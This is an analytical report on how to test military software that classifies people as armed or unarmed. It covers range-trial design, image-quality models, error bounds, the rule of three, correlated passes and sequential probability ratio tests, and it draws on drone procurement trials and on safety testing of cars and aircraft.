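Testers of vehicle recognition systems have long separated familiar conditions from unfamiliar ones. In the mid-1990s, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the US Air Force collected synthetic aperture radar images of military vehicles for the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR) programme. This type of radar builds a picture from echoes recorded along an aircraft's flight path. Researchers still use the public part of the dataset to compare recognition software.

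In the usual test under *standard operating conditions*, researchers train the software to recognize ten types of vehicle using images taken at 17 degrees below the horizontal, then test it on images taken at 15 degrees, mostly of the same vehicles on the same ground. Under *extended operating conditions*, they change something that matters, such as the viewing angle, the version of the tank or the equipment attached to it.

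*Target Classification Using the Deep Convolutional Networks for SAR Images* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reported an accuracy of about 99% under standard conditions and about 96% at an angle of 30 degrees. The error rate rose from roughly 1% to 4%, even though the software had to choose among only four types of vehicle in the second test instead of ten. The change in conditions was also mild, since only the angle was much different.

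*ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation* (Dudgeon, 1998), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, explains why vehicles are hard to recognise. Turrets turn, and crews open hatches and add or remove fuel drums, toolboxes and cables. Each change alters the radar image, and measuring all the combinations is an "onerous task". Dudgeon thought that software could recognise targets with known signatures against a fairly uniform background, usually with at least 50 to 100 pixels on the target. Performance was worse when targets varied or stood among other man-made objects (*confusers*).

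People vary more than tanks because they bend, turn, change clothes and hold the same tool in many ways. For a system that labels people, the equivalent of standard conditions would be a trial with the same actors, props and field as the training images. Extended conditions would mean new actors with new props at another site, in another season. A score from the first kind of trial is little help in predicting performance in the second. Dudgeon similarly argues that running software over a large dataset may give no insight into situations that the data do not include.

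### Predicting recognition from image quality

Before a range trial, the Army can estimate the distances at which a sensor shows enough detail. The older method uses line-pair counts known as the Johnson criteria. N50 is the number of line pairs at which observers succeed half the time. The method is based only on the finest detail a viewer can make out, so it can rate a faint image and a crisp one the same, even though the crisp one is much easier to read.

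The newer *targeting task performance* metric takes the crispness into account. It adds up how far the target's contrast exceeds the minimum a viewer needs, from the coarsest visible detail to the finest. Analysts multiply the total by the size of the target and divide by the range, which gives a number called V. The amount of V that a task requires is V50, and the predicted probability of success is

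P = (V/V50)^β ÷ [1 + (V/V50)^β],

where β is about 1.75 when V equals V50 and rises slowly with V. If a sensor gives twice the required V at 200 metres, P is about 80%. At 400 metres V has halved, so P is 50%, or less if haze reduces the contrast.

Boettcher and colleagues used their trial to measure V50 for people. They blurred the recordings by different amounts to imitate greater distances and asked observers, mostly active-duty soldiers, to choose one of the nine roles. To qualify, the observers first had to score at least 95% on clear videos of a different actor. For the long-wave thermal camera in daylight, V50 was 16 for the ten-second videos and 63 for still pictures. By the formula, an observer with a still picture would have to be at about a quarter of the distance to do as well as one with a video. Movement may explain only part of the difference, because a video showed the actor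 from all sides and a still showed only his front or his left. A system that sees someone for half a second between two walls gets a view more like the still picture.

The same laboratory had already tested smaller objects. Moyer, Hixson and colleagues (2006), in *Probability of identification of small hand-held objects for electro-optic forward-looking infrared systems*, photographed twelve objects, ranging from harmless to potentially lethal, from twelve angles in visible light and two thermal bands. In one experiment they blurred the images step by step to find N50 and V50. In another they also reduced the number of pixels, as distance would. As a check on the values they had measured, they compared the observers' scores in this experiment with the ranges that the Army's models predicted. A related experiment by Krapels, Driggers and colleagues (2005), in *Handheld threat object identification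 performance of 2D visible imagery*, compared flat and three-dimensional pictures at eight resolutions. Its twelve objects included a hand grenade and a mobile phone, which are about the same size.

Adomeit (2012), in *Infrared detection, recognition and identification of handheld objects*, published figures that testers can use directly. He recorded one person holding thirteen objects in front of the chest at four ranges, and asked 17 observers to pick the object from the list. From the results he proposed a standard target with a critical size of 24 centimetres. An observer needs 2.5 line pairs across that size to see that the person is holding something, 3.5 to tell a weapon from civilian equipment, and 5 to name the object.

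At two pixels per line pair, telling a weapon from a tool requires pixels covering about 3.4 centimetres each. The long-wave camera in the Night Vision trial, which had 640 pixels across a ten-degree view, would reach that limit at roughly 125 metres. The 3.4-centimetre pixels are much larger than the six-millimetre pixels that Johnson's rule gave for a rifle five centimetres thick, mainly because Adomeit measures detail across a larger size. He called his values preliminary and wanted further tests with movement, other angles and other ways of carrying the objects. His 17 observers all judged recordings of the same person. Adding observers would give a better estimate of how well people read those recordings but would not add any encounters.

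Testers can use these predictions to place role-players at distances where the images go from easy to impossible to classify, instead of spending days at ranges where every system succeeds. The predictions cannot replace the trial, because they describe human observers, and software may fail on images that people classify easily. They are also least informative about rare errors. Boettcher and colleagues assumed that even expert observers level off at 90% correct, so their formula does not distinguish a 5% error rate from a 0.5% one. Many of the errors it includes, such as mistaking a US soldier for a US marine, have nothing to do with whether someone is armed.

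The tests also gave observers a list that always contained the right answer. An observer who knows that a long object must be one of thirteen things can find the best match by elimination, but a soldier who sees an unfamiliar farm tool has no list to work from.

### Trials in 2025 and 2026

The Army's C5ISR Center, successor to the organisation that ran the Night Vision laboratory, is now adapting aided target recognition for drones. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about government contracting, the centre tried the software with an operational unit and used the soldiers' comments to improve it. The centre is now combining the software with another programme that lets groups of drones work together, and then plans to test it in live flight at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona.

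The centre trains its models on images from a range of environments so that they can find hidden or camouflaged targets in poor conditions. This is a sensible response to the MSTAR problem. However, the public description gives no error rates and refers only to "relevant targets", without specifying whether these include people or whether the software separates armed people from unarmed ones. Soldiers can report that the software raises too many alerts or is awkward to use, but they can report a false armed label only if they find out that the person was unarmed.

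The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program buys cheap one-way attack drones after competitions called Gauntlets. For the second Gauntlet, 49 companies brought 79 types of drone to qualifying trials at Camp Grayling in Michigan, according to Alaska Native News. The scenarios included long-range strikes and close-quarters assaults, and the organisers planned to add night operations and more complex urban settings in the main event. The programme aims to field more than 200,000 "lethal, artificial intelligence-enabled drones" by 2027.

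In *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, Harper (2026) reports the results of the Gauntlet's main event at Fort Carson, Colorado. Military operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone from 19 companies. All eleven drones that officials tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24% of those in the first Gauntlet had reached 10 kilometres. Separate leaderboards ranked the companies for deep strike and close-quarters battle, and the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the leaders.

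These results show whether a drone can fly to its target and hit it. Neither Harper's report nor the account of the qualifying trials mentions scoring the classification of people or gives a rate of false armed labels. That is understandable when operators pick the targets themselves. It would be a serious gap if software on the same drones began to identify armed people, because a high place on the leaderboard would provide no evidence about that software.

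The number of sorties might also make the testing look more extensive than it was. Each type of drone flew about 81 on average, so even if every sortie had passed one unarmed person, each type would have had about 81 encounters, spread over different ranges, light and surroundings. Still, organisers could add role-players with shovels and tripods to a later Gauntlet fairly cheaply, since the drones, operators and cameras will be there anyway. Harper reports that the third Gauntlet is due about six months after the second.

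### What a range leaves out

The people on a range seldom closely resemble the people who live where soldiers will use the system. The seven actors in the Night Vision trial were all men of average build. They walked on a grassy field in Maryland in late July, and their civilian clothes and props came from the laboratory's stock. This was practical, but the trial included no children, no old people leaning on sticks and nobody carrying a baby or a load of firewood.

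Local habits are harder to copy than clothes. An actor given a hoe carries it the way he thinks a farmer would, but a farmer may carry it across both shoulders with a water can on each end, or tie it to a bicycle. It helps to hire people from the region and ask them to bring their own tools, though the trial will still miss whatever nobody thought to include. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that AI components whose inner workings testers cannot inspect have "unknown performance in untested scenarios". It also lists the realism of test data as a problem.

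Fear changes how people move. Civilians who hear shooting run, crouch behind walls or clutch their belongings, and someone who kneels and holds a bag against his chest can look like someone aiming a rifle. Role-players can imitate these postures, but they know that nobody will hurt them. Operators are also calmer in a trial than in combat. In the Night Vision trial they had unlimited time to answer, while a soldier under fire may have a few seconds to decide whether to trust an alert. A time limit can recreate the time pressure, but not the fear of being shot after dismissing a real weapon.

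Role-players also carry their weapons as the testers tell them to. A real opponent who learns that the software detects rifles by their long, thin shape can wrap his rifle in cloth or hide it in a bundle of tools. The guidebook recommends adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail, and a good team will find some of these tricks. But the team has only days or weeks on the range, while an opponent can keep trying for as long as the system is in use. If the developer lowers the threshold to catch disguised rifles, the system will also label more people who are carrying only tools as armed. The rates of missed weapons and false alarms will then both differ from those measured on the range.

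## How many trials does it take to bound an error rate?

A system can make no errors in a trial and still mislabel people regularly in use, because the trial was too short for an error to occur. Testers therefore calculate an *error bound*, the highest error rate compatible with the results at a stated confidence level. The calculation needs only the number of encounters and the number of errors. But it assumes that the encounters are independent and resemble the ones soldiers will face, and range trials often meet neither condition.

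### When the trial produces no errors

Suppose a system mislabels unarmed people as armed with probability p. If encounters are independent, it labels n unarmed people in a row correctly with probability (1 − p)^n. A system that mislabels 1% of unarmed people would get through 100 encounters with them without an error 37% of the time, so such a result is only weak evidence that the error rate is below 1%.

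To find the bound, testers look for the error rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

At any higher error rate, an error-free trial would be even less likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives the bound from an error-free trial of n encounters, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Solving for n gives the number of error-free encounters needed for a chosen bound, n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). For a bound of 1%, n is 298.07, so testers need 299 error-free encounters.

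If a system makes no errors in n trials, the *rule of three* puts the 95% upper bound on its error rate at about 3/n. This is close to the exact bound because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it to bound the rate of side effects that nobody in a trial suffered, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. The weak acceptance test described earlier, in which a system labelled 20 unarmed people without an error, is too small for the rule, but the exact formula gives a bound of 14%.

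The rule of three applies only at 95% confidence, but *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a version for other levels. Kalra and Paddock note in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report on automated cars, that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level, a bound of 1% requires 69 error-free encounters, while 99% confidence requires 459. Since the Pentagon's testing manual does not set a level, a programme could report a 1% bound after either 69 or 459 error-free encounters.

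Each type of error needs its own sample, because false armed labels occur only with unarmed people and missed weapons only with armed people. Bounding both rates at 1% therefore takes 299 error-free encounters with each group. In the earlier example where nine in ten "armed" labels had to be right, the system could mislabel only about 0.5% of unarmed people. Showing that the rate is that low takes 598 error-free encounters with unarmed people.

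### When the trial produces some errors

A test that tolerates no errors will reject many good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 299 encounters and failing the test. This chance of rejecting a good system is called the *producer's risk*. The *consumer's risk*, the chance of accepting a bad system, is 5% in this test for a system right at the limit and lower for worse ones.

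Testers can reduce the producer's risk by running a longer trial and allowing an error or two. If they allow one, they need enough encounters that a system at the limit would make no errors or exactly one only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05.

For p = 1%, the answer is 473 encounters. A system at the limit then has a 0.9% chance of making no errors and a 4.1% chance of making one. For k errors, the sum has a term for every count from zero to k:

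Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n encounters go wrong. The value of p that solves this equation is the upper end of the *Clopper–Pearson interval*, which two statisticians of those names published in 1934. The lower end is the rate at which k or more errors would be just as unlikely. If a system makes one error in 400 encounters, its observed rate is 0.25%, but the upper bound is 1.18%, so the trial does not support a limit of 1%.

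Statistical software often reports a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end, instead of a one-sided bound, which leaves 5% at the top. For 299 error-free encounters, the two-sided interval's upper limit is 1.23%. Testers should specify which version they will use before the trial, or two laboratories could reach different verdicts on the same results.

The table below gives the number of encounters needed at 95% confidence. It assumes that a range can stage 40 independent encounters a day. Each one requires finding a new person and changing the clothes, object and position, which takes longer than the two minutes needed to send someone past the sensor.

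| Bound on the error rate | Errors allowed | Encounters needed | Range days | Chance of rejecting a system ten times better than the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 299 | 8 | 26% |
| 1% | 1 | 473 | 12 | 8% |
| 1% | 2 | 628 | 16 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 2,995 | 75 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 0 | 29,956 | 749 | 26% |

At 250 working days a year, the last row takes three years, by which time the developer will probably have replaced the software.

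Few systems will be ten times better than they need to be. If the true rate is 0.5% and the limit is 1%, the 299-encounter test rejects the system 78% of the time. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a formula for choosing the sample size so that both risks stay small:

n ≥ [z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀))]² ÷ (p₀ − p)².

Here p₀ is the limit, p is the rate that testers expect, and z₁ and z₂ are both 1.645 if each risk is 5%. For a limit of 1% and an expected rate of 0.5%, the formula gives about 3,130 encounters, or 78 range days. A buyer who wants a short trial should therefore look for a system with an error rate far below the limit.

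Testers have to set the number of allowed errors in advance. Suppose they plan to accept a system if it makes no errors in 299 encounters, but it makes one, so they decide to extend the test to 473 encounters in total and accept the system if it makes no more. A system at the 1% limit can now pass at either point, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to nearly 8%. Stopping early or continuing based on the results is legitimate only if the plan allowed for it from the start.

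### What 95% confidence does and does not mean

The 95% means that if testers repeated the trial many times with new encounters and calculated a bound each time, at least 95% of the bounds would be at or above the true error rate. Kalra and Paddock point out that once a trial is over, the true rate either lies within the calculated range or does not.

The probability that a system that passes is good enough depends on how good such systems usually are, so it is not necessarily 95%. Suppose developers submit 100 systems. Ninety have error rates just above 1%, and ten have rates of 0.1%. About four or five of the bad systems and seven of the good ones will pass a test that requires 299 encounters without an error. More than a third of the systems that pass will then be bad, even though the test rejects about 95% of the bad systems, as it was designed to.

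Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with a prior belief to give a probability for what will happen next. In their example, an observer who starts with no useful knowledge and watches a system run for some time without failing should expect an even chance of a failure before it has run that long again. For a classifier, an error-free trial of 299 people leaves roughly an even chance of an error among the next 299. If 10,000 unarmed people walk past a market camera in ten hours, 299 pass it in about 18 minutes.

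The confidence level also applies to only one bound at a time. If testers calculate separate 95% bounds for shovels, tripods, pipes and empty hands, the chance that at least one of the four bounds is too low can reach 19%. They can correct for this by using a higher confidence level for each bound, which takes more encounters.

### Frames and repeated passes

If 30 role-players make 100 passes each, the testers do not have 3,000 independent results, so the trial may not be enough to bound an error rate at 0.1%. If the software correctly labels a man with a shovel on his first 99 passes, it will probably do so on the hundredth, so that pass adds very little information. Consecutive video frames are even more alike because they show the same man a fraction of a second apart.

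Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of passes per person and ρ measures how much more alike the results for one person are than the results for different people. If ρ is 0, another pass by the same person is as informative as a pass by someone new. If ρ is 1, all of a person's passes give the same result and together count as one. Dividing the number of passes by the design effect gives the number of independent encounters they are worth.

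If the 3,000 passes come in groups of 100 and the correlation within each group (ρ) is assumed to be 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8. The passes then provide about as much information as 144 independent encounters, so an error-free result bounds the error rate near 2%. The bound would be 0.1% if all 3,000 passes were independent.

Having the same people make more passes hardly helps, because their results are never worth more encounters than the number of people divided by ρ, or 150 encounters here. It is better to recruit more people. If 300 role-players made ten passes each, the same 3,000 passes would be worth about 1,070 encounters, and an error-free result would give a bound of about 0.3%. The Army's Night Vision trial had only seven actors. At the same ρ, a classifier trial with seven actors could never be worth more than 35 encounters, and a perfect score would still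 leave a bound of about 8%.

These figures are approximate. The design effect describes how repeated measurements make an average less precise, and putting the reduced number into the zero-error formula is a rule of thumb. Testers also cannot estimate ρ from an error-free trial, because all the results are the same. They can take a value from earlier trials that produced errors, or show the bound for several values. For the 3,000 passes by 30 people, the bound is about 0.6% if ρ is 0.05 and 9.5% if ρ is 1.

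Encounters can share objects, backgrounds and lighting as well as people. If all 30 role-players carry the same shovel across the same field on the same overcast afternoon, the trial has tested one shovel, one background and one kind of light. The assumed 40 independent encounters a day would then be far too high, even with a new actor for each one.

### What software and car testing showed

The same arithmetic applies to aircraft software, where the required failure rates are extremely low. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. They assumed that the software has the same small chance p of failing on each input, independently of the others, so the chance of getting through n inputs without a failure is again (1 −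 p)^n. Software that just met the requirement would fail about once in ten billion hours. Testing one copy would take more than a million years on average to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

Finding and fixing errors does not remove the need for long testing. Littlewood and Strigini show this with failure data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Engineers find and fix the common faults early, so the faults that remain seldom appear. Developers of a weapon detector would likewise learn that it mistakes mobile phones for weapons long before they learned that it makes the same mistake with an unusual farm tool.

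A fix can also create a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except a long run without failures afterwards. The problem is worse for neural networks because, as Wiesbrock explains, developers cannot find the place where a network went wrong and repair it. They retrain it instead, and extra training on shovels can change how it labels tripods. Error-free encounters with the old version therefore count towards the bound for the new one only if testers run the new version on them and the developer has not used them for training.

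Kalra and Paddock applied similar calculations to automated cars. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Reported crashes are much more common, at 190 per 100 million miles, so showing the same for crashes would take that fleet a month of driving without one.

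More ambitious claims take much longer to support. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. By the same reasoning, estimating a false-armed rate of about 1% to within 20% requires about 96 errors, which takes 9,600 encounters. Developers may also want to claim that their software makes fewer errors than soldiers. If soldiers mislabel 1% of unarmed people and the software mislabels 0.8%, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 12,400 encounters for an 80% chance of showing the difference at 95% confidence. That is about 310 range days, and it assumes that testers already know the soldiers' rate exactly.

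Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, was more optimistic about cars. He calculated that validating a "Vision Zero" target for fatal crashes would take only millions of miles in California, the United States and China, but 1.9 billion in Sweden, where conventional cars already have very few fatal crashes. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* thought it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to developers' existing evidence, but the calculation from miles alone still shows which claims are overoptimistic.

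### Which of these limits apply to classifying people

Much of the pessimism about testing aircraft software does not apply here, because a system that labels people can be useful with a far higher error rate. Butler and Finelli call anything worse than one failure in a thousand hours "low reliability". A system that classifies 100 unarmed people an hour and mislabels 0.1% of them makes an error every ten hours on average, which is frequent enough to measure on a test range.

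Testing becomes difficult again when the system sees very large numbers of people. Suppose 10,000 unarmed people pass a camera each day and a commander will tolerate one false armed label a month. The system can then mislabel at most one unarmed person in 300,000. Showing this would take about 900,000 error-free encounters, or more than 60 years of daily testing at the range.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that testers can run much faster. A classifier partly fits, because a computer can work through recorded encounters in far less time than it took to film them. But they note that checking an answer can take longer than producing it. Checking a classifier can be slow because someone has to establish whether each person labelled armed was carrying a weapon, whereas a fatal car crash is hard to overlook.

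In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini observed that cheap computing had made very large simulated tests possible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the *oracle*, the source of the correct answers, are reliable. In a test of 29,956 encounters that allows no errors, a single mistake in the clerk's log could fail a perfect system. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a universal limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000. The limit depends on the system, the evidence that testers can collect and the money they have.

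Developers might combine two detectors to reach a very low error rate. Suppose a video detector and a thermal detector each mislabel 1% of unarmed people, and the system reports a weapon only when both do. If their errors were independent, both would mislabel the same unarmed person in one encounter in 10,000. Testers who assumed this might claim a rate of 0.01% after showing a 1% rate for each detector, which takes a few hundred encounters instead of 29,956.

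Butler and Finelli warn against this argument. They cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more simultaneous failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every version. The video and thermal detectors may both misclassify a man 600 metres away who is aiming a long pipe. Testers therefore have to count the errors of the combined system, and showing that its error rate is no higher than 0.01% takes as many encounters as it would for a single detector.

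### Drawing the trials from the right population

The zero-error formula treats each test encounter as a random draw from those the system will meet in use. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper says that software test cases must likewise be statistically representative, and that a reliability figure applies only to one particular environment. The miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation are more representative than range trials because the cars drive on public roads in ordinary traffic.

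An error bound, like a measured error rate, depends on the mix of encounters tested. Suppose a system never mislabels people with empty hands but labels 10% of people carrying long tools as armed. Testers stage 299 encounters with unarmed people, 15 of whom carry long tools. The system's error rate for this mix is 0.5%, and it has about a one in five chance of making no errors. If it makes none, the 1% bound is correct for people like those in the test. But in a farming district at harvest, where 40% of people carry long tools, the same system would mislabel 4% of unarmed people. Testing another thousand encounters in the original proportions would not make the bound apply there.

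Testers can weight the results to match the district, but they may have little data on the people who count most in the weighted result. Fifteen error-free encounters with people carrying long tools show only that the error rate for that group is likely below 18%. Since the group makes up 40% of the district's people, it alone could raise the overall error rate to about 7%. Wiesbrock also warns that testers who re-weight old results must recalculate their statistical significance.

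Wiesbrock proposes listing the kinds of situation a system will face, estimating how often each occurs, and drawing test cases at random in those proportions, so that the bound holds in use. He demonstrates the modelling on automatic trains, whose operators can check how often it rains or how sharply a line curves. A force preparing to deploy abroad may have no comparable figures for how many people there carry hoes.

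The proportions can also change because opponents adapt to the system. If more fighters start to disguise their rifles, a bound on the rate of missed weapons, calculated from a random sample of last year's fighters, will be too low, however large the sample.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) state more broadly, in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, that test results support a claim about a fielded system only to the extent that the tested version, conditions, sampled cases and measures match real operations. Their study concerns AI agents and excludes classical machine learning, but this condition applies equally to a detector that labels people.

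Even when a test sample is perfectly representative, the average error rate can hide a dangerously high rate for one group. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a train system is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million on the tracks. It misses light-skinned people at a hundredth of that rate and dark-skinned people at twice that rate. If the two groups are equally common, the average is approximately at the limit, although the system misses half the population twice as often as the requirement allows.

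Testers can prevent this by setting a separate bound for each group that matters. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, applies the rule of three to subgroups of patients, using the number of people in each subgroup. Bounding the error rate at 1% for each of four groups, unarmed people with shovels, tripods, pipes or empty hands, takes 1,196 error-free encounters (299 for each group), or 30 range days. This is manageable when testers can choose what people carry. If they sampled people at random and only one in 200 belonged to the group of interest, they would need about 60,000 encounters to see 299 people from that group.

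## How much testing does sequential sampling save?

The plans described so far fix the number of encounters before the trial begins. In *sequential sampling*, testers fix a stopping rule instead. They update the evidence after each encounter and stop once it is strong enough to accept or reject the system. This shortens the average trial of a good system by about a third in the example below, but showing that an error rate is very low still takes years.

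### From naval gunnery to reliability testing

In the Second World War, testing new ordnance could take thousands of rounds, according to Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians Survivorship Bias and Sequential Analysis* (2020), which draws on the recollections of statistician Allen Wallis. Captain Garret Schuyler of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance thought this wasteful, because an experienced officer could often see after a few hundred rounds that a new method was plainly better or worse. He wanted a rule, set in advance, for ending tests early.

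*A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020) describes how the question reached Abraham Wald, a member of the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. In 1943 he answered it with the *sequential probability ratio test*. Officials thought the method useful enough to keep secret from the enemy for a time, and Wald did not publish the full theory until *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

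The test later became part of military reliability testing. The Department of Defense's *Reliability Test Methods, Plans, and Environments for Engineering, Development Qualification, and Production* (MIL-HDBK-781A) offers eight ready-made sequential plans. The plans test the average time between equipment failures rather than the number of errors per person, but the arithmetic is much the same. Willard (1984) applied a version with a maximum length to the annual tests of a missile system and concluded that the tests could be smaller.

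Even so, Wojton and colleagues found that recent defence testing had underused sequential methods. Test plans often fix the number of runs and the resources long before the first result. Scoring a run can take longer than the gap between runs, and the parties involved may disagree about the score.

### How the test reaches a decision

Testers first choose an error rate g low enough that they want to accept the system and a rate b high enough that they want to reject it. They also choose the producer's risk α, which is the probability of rejecting a system with rate g, and the consumer's risk β, which is the probability of accepting one with rate b. In this example, g is 0.5% false armed labels, b is 2%, and both risks are 5%.

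After each encounter with an unarmed person, the testers calculate the *likelihood ratio*. This is the probability of the results so far if the error rate is b, divided by their probability if it is g. Taking the logarithm lets them add a number after each encounter instead of multiplying. After n encounters with k errors, the total is

k ln(b/g) + (n − k) ln[(1 − b)/(1 − g)].

The bad system is four times as likely as the good one to make an error, so each error adds ln 4, or 1.386. The good system is slightly more likely to give a correct label, so each correct label subtracts 0.01519. About 91 correct labels therefore cancel one error.

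The trial continues as long as the total stays between two boundaries:

- accept the system if the total falls to ln[β/(1 − α)], here −2.944
- reject it if the total rises to ln[(1 − β)/α], here 2.944

Since 2.944 is ln 19, testers accept the system once the results are at least 19 times as likely from a good system as from a bad one. Every series of results that leads to acceptance is therefore at most 1/19 as likely from a bad system, so the consumer's risk, the probability of accepting a bad system, is at most 1/19, or 5.3%.

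Testers can work out the whole plan in advance and take it to the range as a table.

| Errors so far | Accept at encounter | Reject if the latest error came by encounter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 194 | – |
| 1 | 287 | – |
| 2 | 379 | – |
| 3 | 471 | 82 |
| 4 | 563 | 175 |
| 5 | 656 | 267 |
| 6 | 748 | 359 |

A system that makes no errors passes after 194 encounters, and each error adds about 92 to that number. Two errors are never enough to reject a system, but a third is enough if it comes by encounter 82. If the third error comes at encounter 100, the trial continues, and the system passes at encounter 471 if it makes no more errors.

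A fixed plan that allows no errors would need only 149 encounters to bound the error rate at 2%. The sequential plan requires 194 because a system that makes an error can still pass later, which would otherwise raise the consumer's risk. In return, good systems are much more likely to pass the sequential plan than the 149-encounter test, which would reject a system with an error rate of 0.5% more than half the time.

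### The average length of a trial

Wald's formula for the average length of a trial divides the average final total by the average change per encounter. For the good system, 95% of trials end near −2.944 and 5% near 2.944, so the average final total is −2.650. The average change per encounter is 0.005 × 1.386 − 0.995 × 0.01519, or −0.00818. The average trial therefore takes 324 encounters. The same calculation for the bad system gives 206.

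These estimates are too low, especially for the bad system, because the formula assumes that each trial ends exactly on a boundary. Each error raises the total by 1.386, so the error that leads to rejection usually carries the total well past the upper boundary, and rejection takes more evidence than the formula includes. Adding up the probabilities of all possible series of results gives averages of about 336 encounters for the good system and 244 for the bad one. The actual risks are about 3% for the producer and 5% for the consumer.

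A comparable fixed plan has 523 encounters and accepts a system that makes up to five errors. Testers can stop at the sixth error because the system has already failed. The table compares the two plans, assuming testers stop the fixed plan at that point.

| True error rate | Sequential plan: chance of passing | Sequential plan: average encounters | Fixed plan: chance of passing | Fixed plan: average encounters |
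|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 97% | 336 | 95% | 518 |
| 1% | 62% | 480 | 58% | 464 |
| 2% | 5% | 244 | 5% | 296 |

Sequential sampling shortens the average trial by 35% for the good system and 18% for the bad one. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that, of all tests with the same risks, the sequential probability ratio test needs the fewest encounters on average at the two chosen rates.

The proof does not cover the rates in between, and at 1% the sequential plan is slightly longer. At that rate, the errors and the correct labels almost cancel out, so the total wanders between the boundaries. About a third of trials last longer than 523 encounters, and roughly one in eleven lasts longer than 1,000.

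A system with a 1% rate also passes more than half the time. Testers who choose 0.5% and 2% accept this, because the plan controls the risks only at those two rates. A buyer who would be unhappy with 1% should set b at 1% or lower. But moving the two rates closer together makes trials much longer. If g were 1% and b stayed at 2%, the good system would need an average of about 850 encounters by Wald's formula, instead of 324.

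Testers need a separate running total for missed weapons, which they update after each encounter with an armed person. They can run both tests in the same trial, but the trial ends only when both totals have reached a boundary, so on average it takes longer than either test would alone.

Developers have started to use the same test on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps. *AgentAssay* (2026) calculates how many trials are needed to detect a drop in an agent's success rate from 90% to 80%. A fixed test needs 109 trials, while the sequential test needs an average of 52 if the rate hasn't dropped and 34 if it has.

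Such comparisons depend on the choice of fixed test. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) compares about 58 sessions for a sequential test with 184 for a fixed one, where the two success rates are 85% and 95%. The 184 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that doesn't account for the fact that results vary less when the success rate is high. The sample-size formula given earlier from Wiesbrock does account for this and requires about 90 sessions, which reduces the saving from roughly two-thirds to a third.

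### Very low error rates

The number of encounters needed grows in inverse proportion to the error rates. If g is 0.0025% and b is 0.01%, b is still four times g, so an error still adds 1.386 to the total. But a correct label now subtracts only 0.000075, because a system with either error rate would almost always label an unarmed person correctly. The system needs about 39,300 error-free encounters to pass, and each error adds another 18,500.

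At 40 encounters a day and 250 working days a year, an error-free trial would take almost four years. By Wald's formula, a good system would need about 65,700 encounters on average, or six and a half years. A comparable fixed plan would need about 105,000, or ten and a half years. Sequential sampling would therefore save about four years, which is a large saving, but six and a half years is still too long to be practical.

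### Setting a maximum length

A sequential trial can go on for a long time, so testers usually set a maximum length, which statisticians call *truncation*. All the sequential plans in the Department of Defense handbook have one. In a worked example, good equipment runs for an average of 200 hours between failures and bad equipment for 100, and the risks of rejecting good equipment and accepting bad equipment are both 10%. The equipment passes after about 440 hours without a failure, and each failure adds about 139 hours to that. The test ends no later than the fifteenth failure or 2,060 hours, whichever comes first.

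Ending a trial before it reaches a decision changes the risks. Suppose testers cap the plan for false armed labels at 523 encounters and accept any undecided system with no more than five errors. The producer's risk rises from about 3% to 5%, and the consumer's risk from 5% to 7%. Rejecting every undecided system instead would lower the consumer's risk to about 4% but turn away 17% of good systems. Testers have to choose the rule for undecided systems before the trial and calculate the risks with the cap included.

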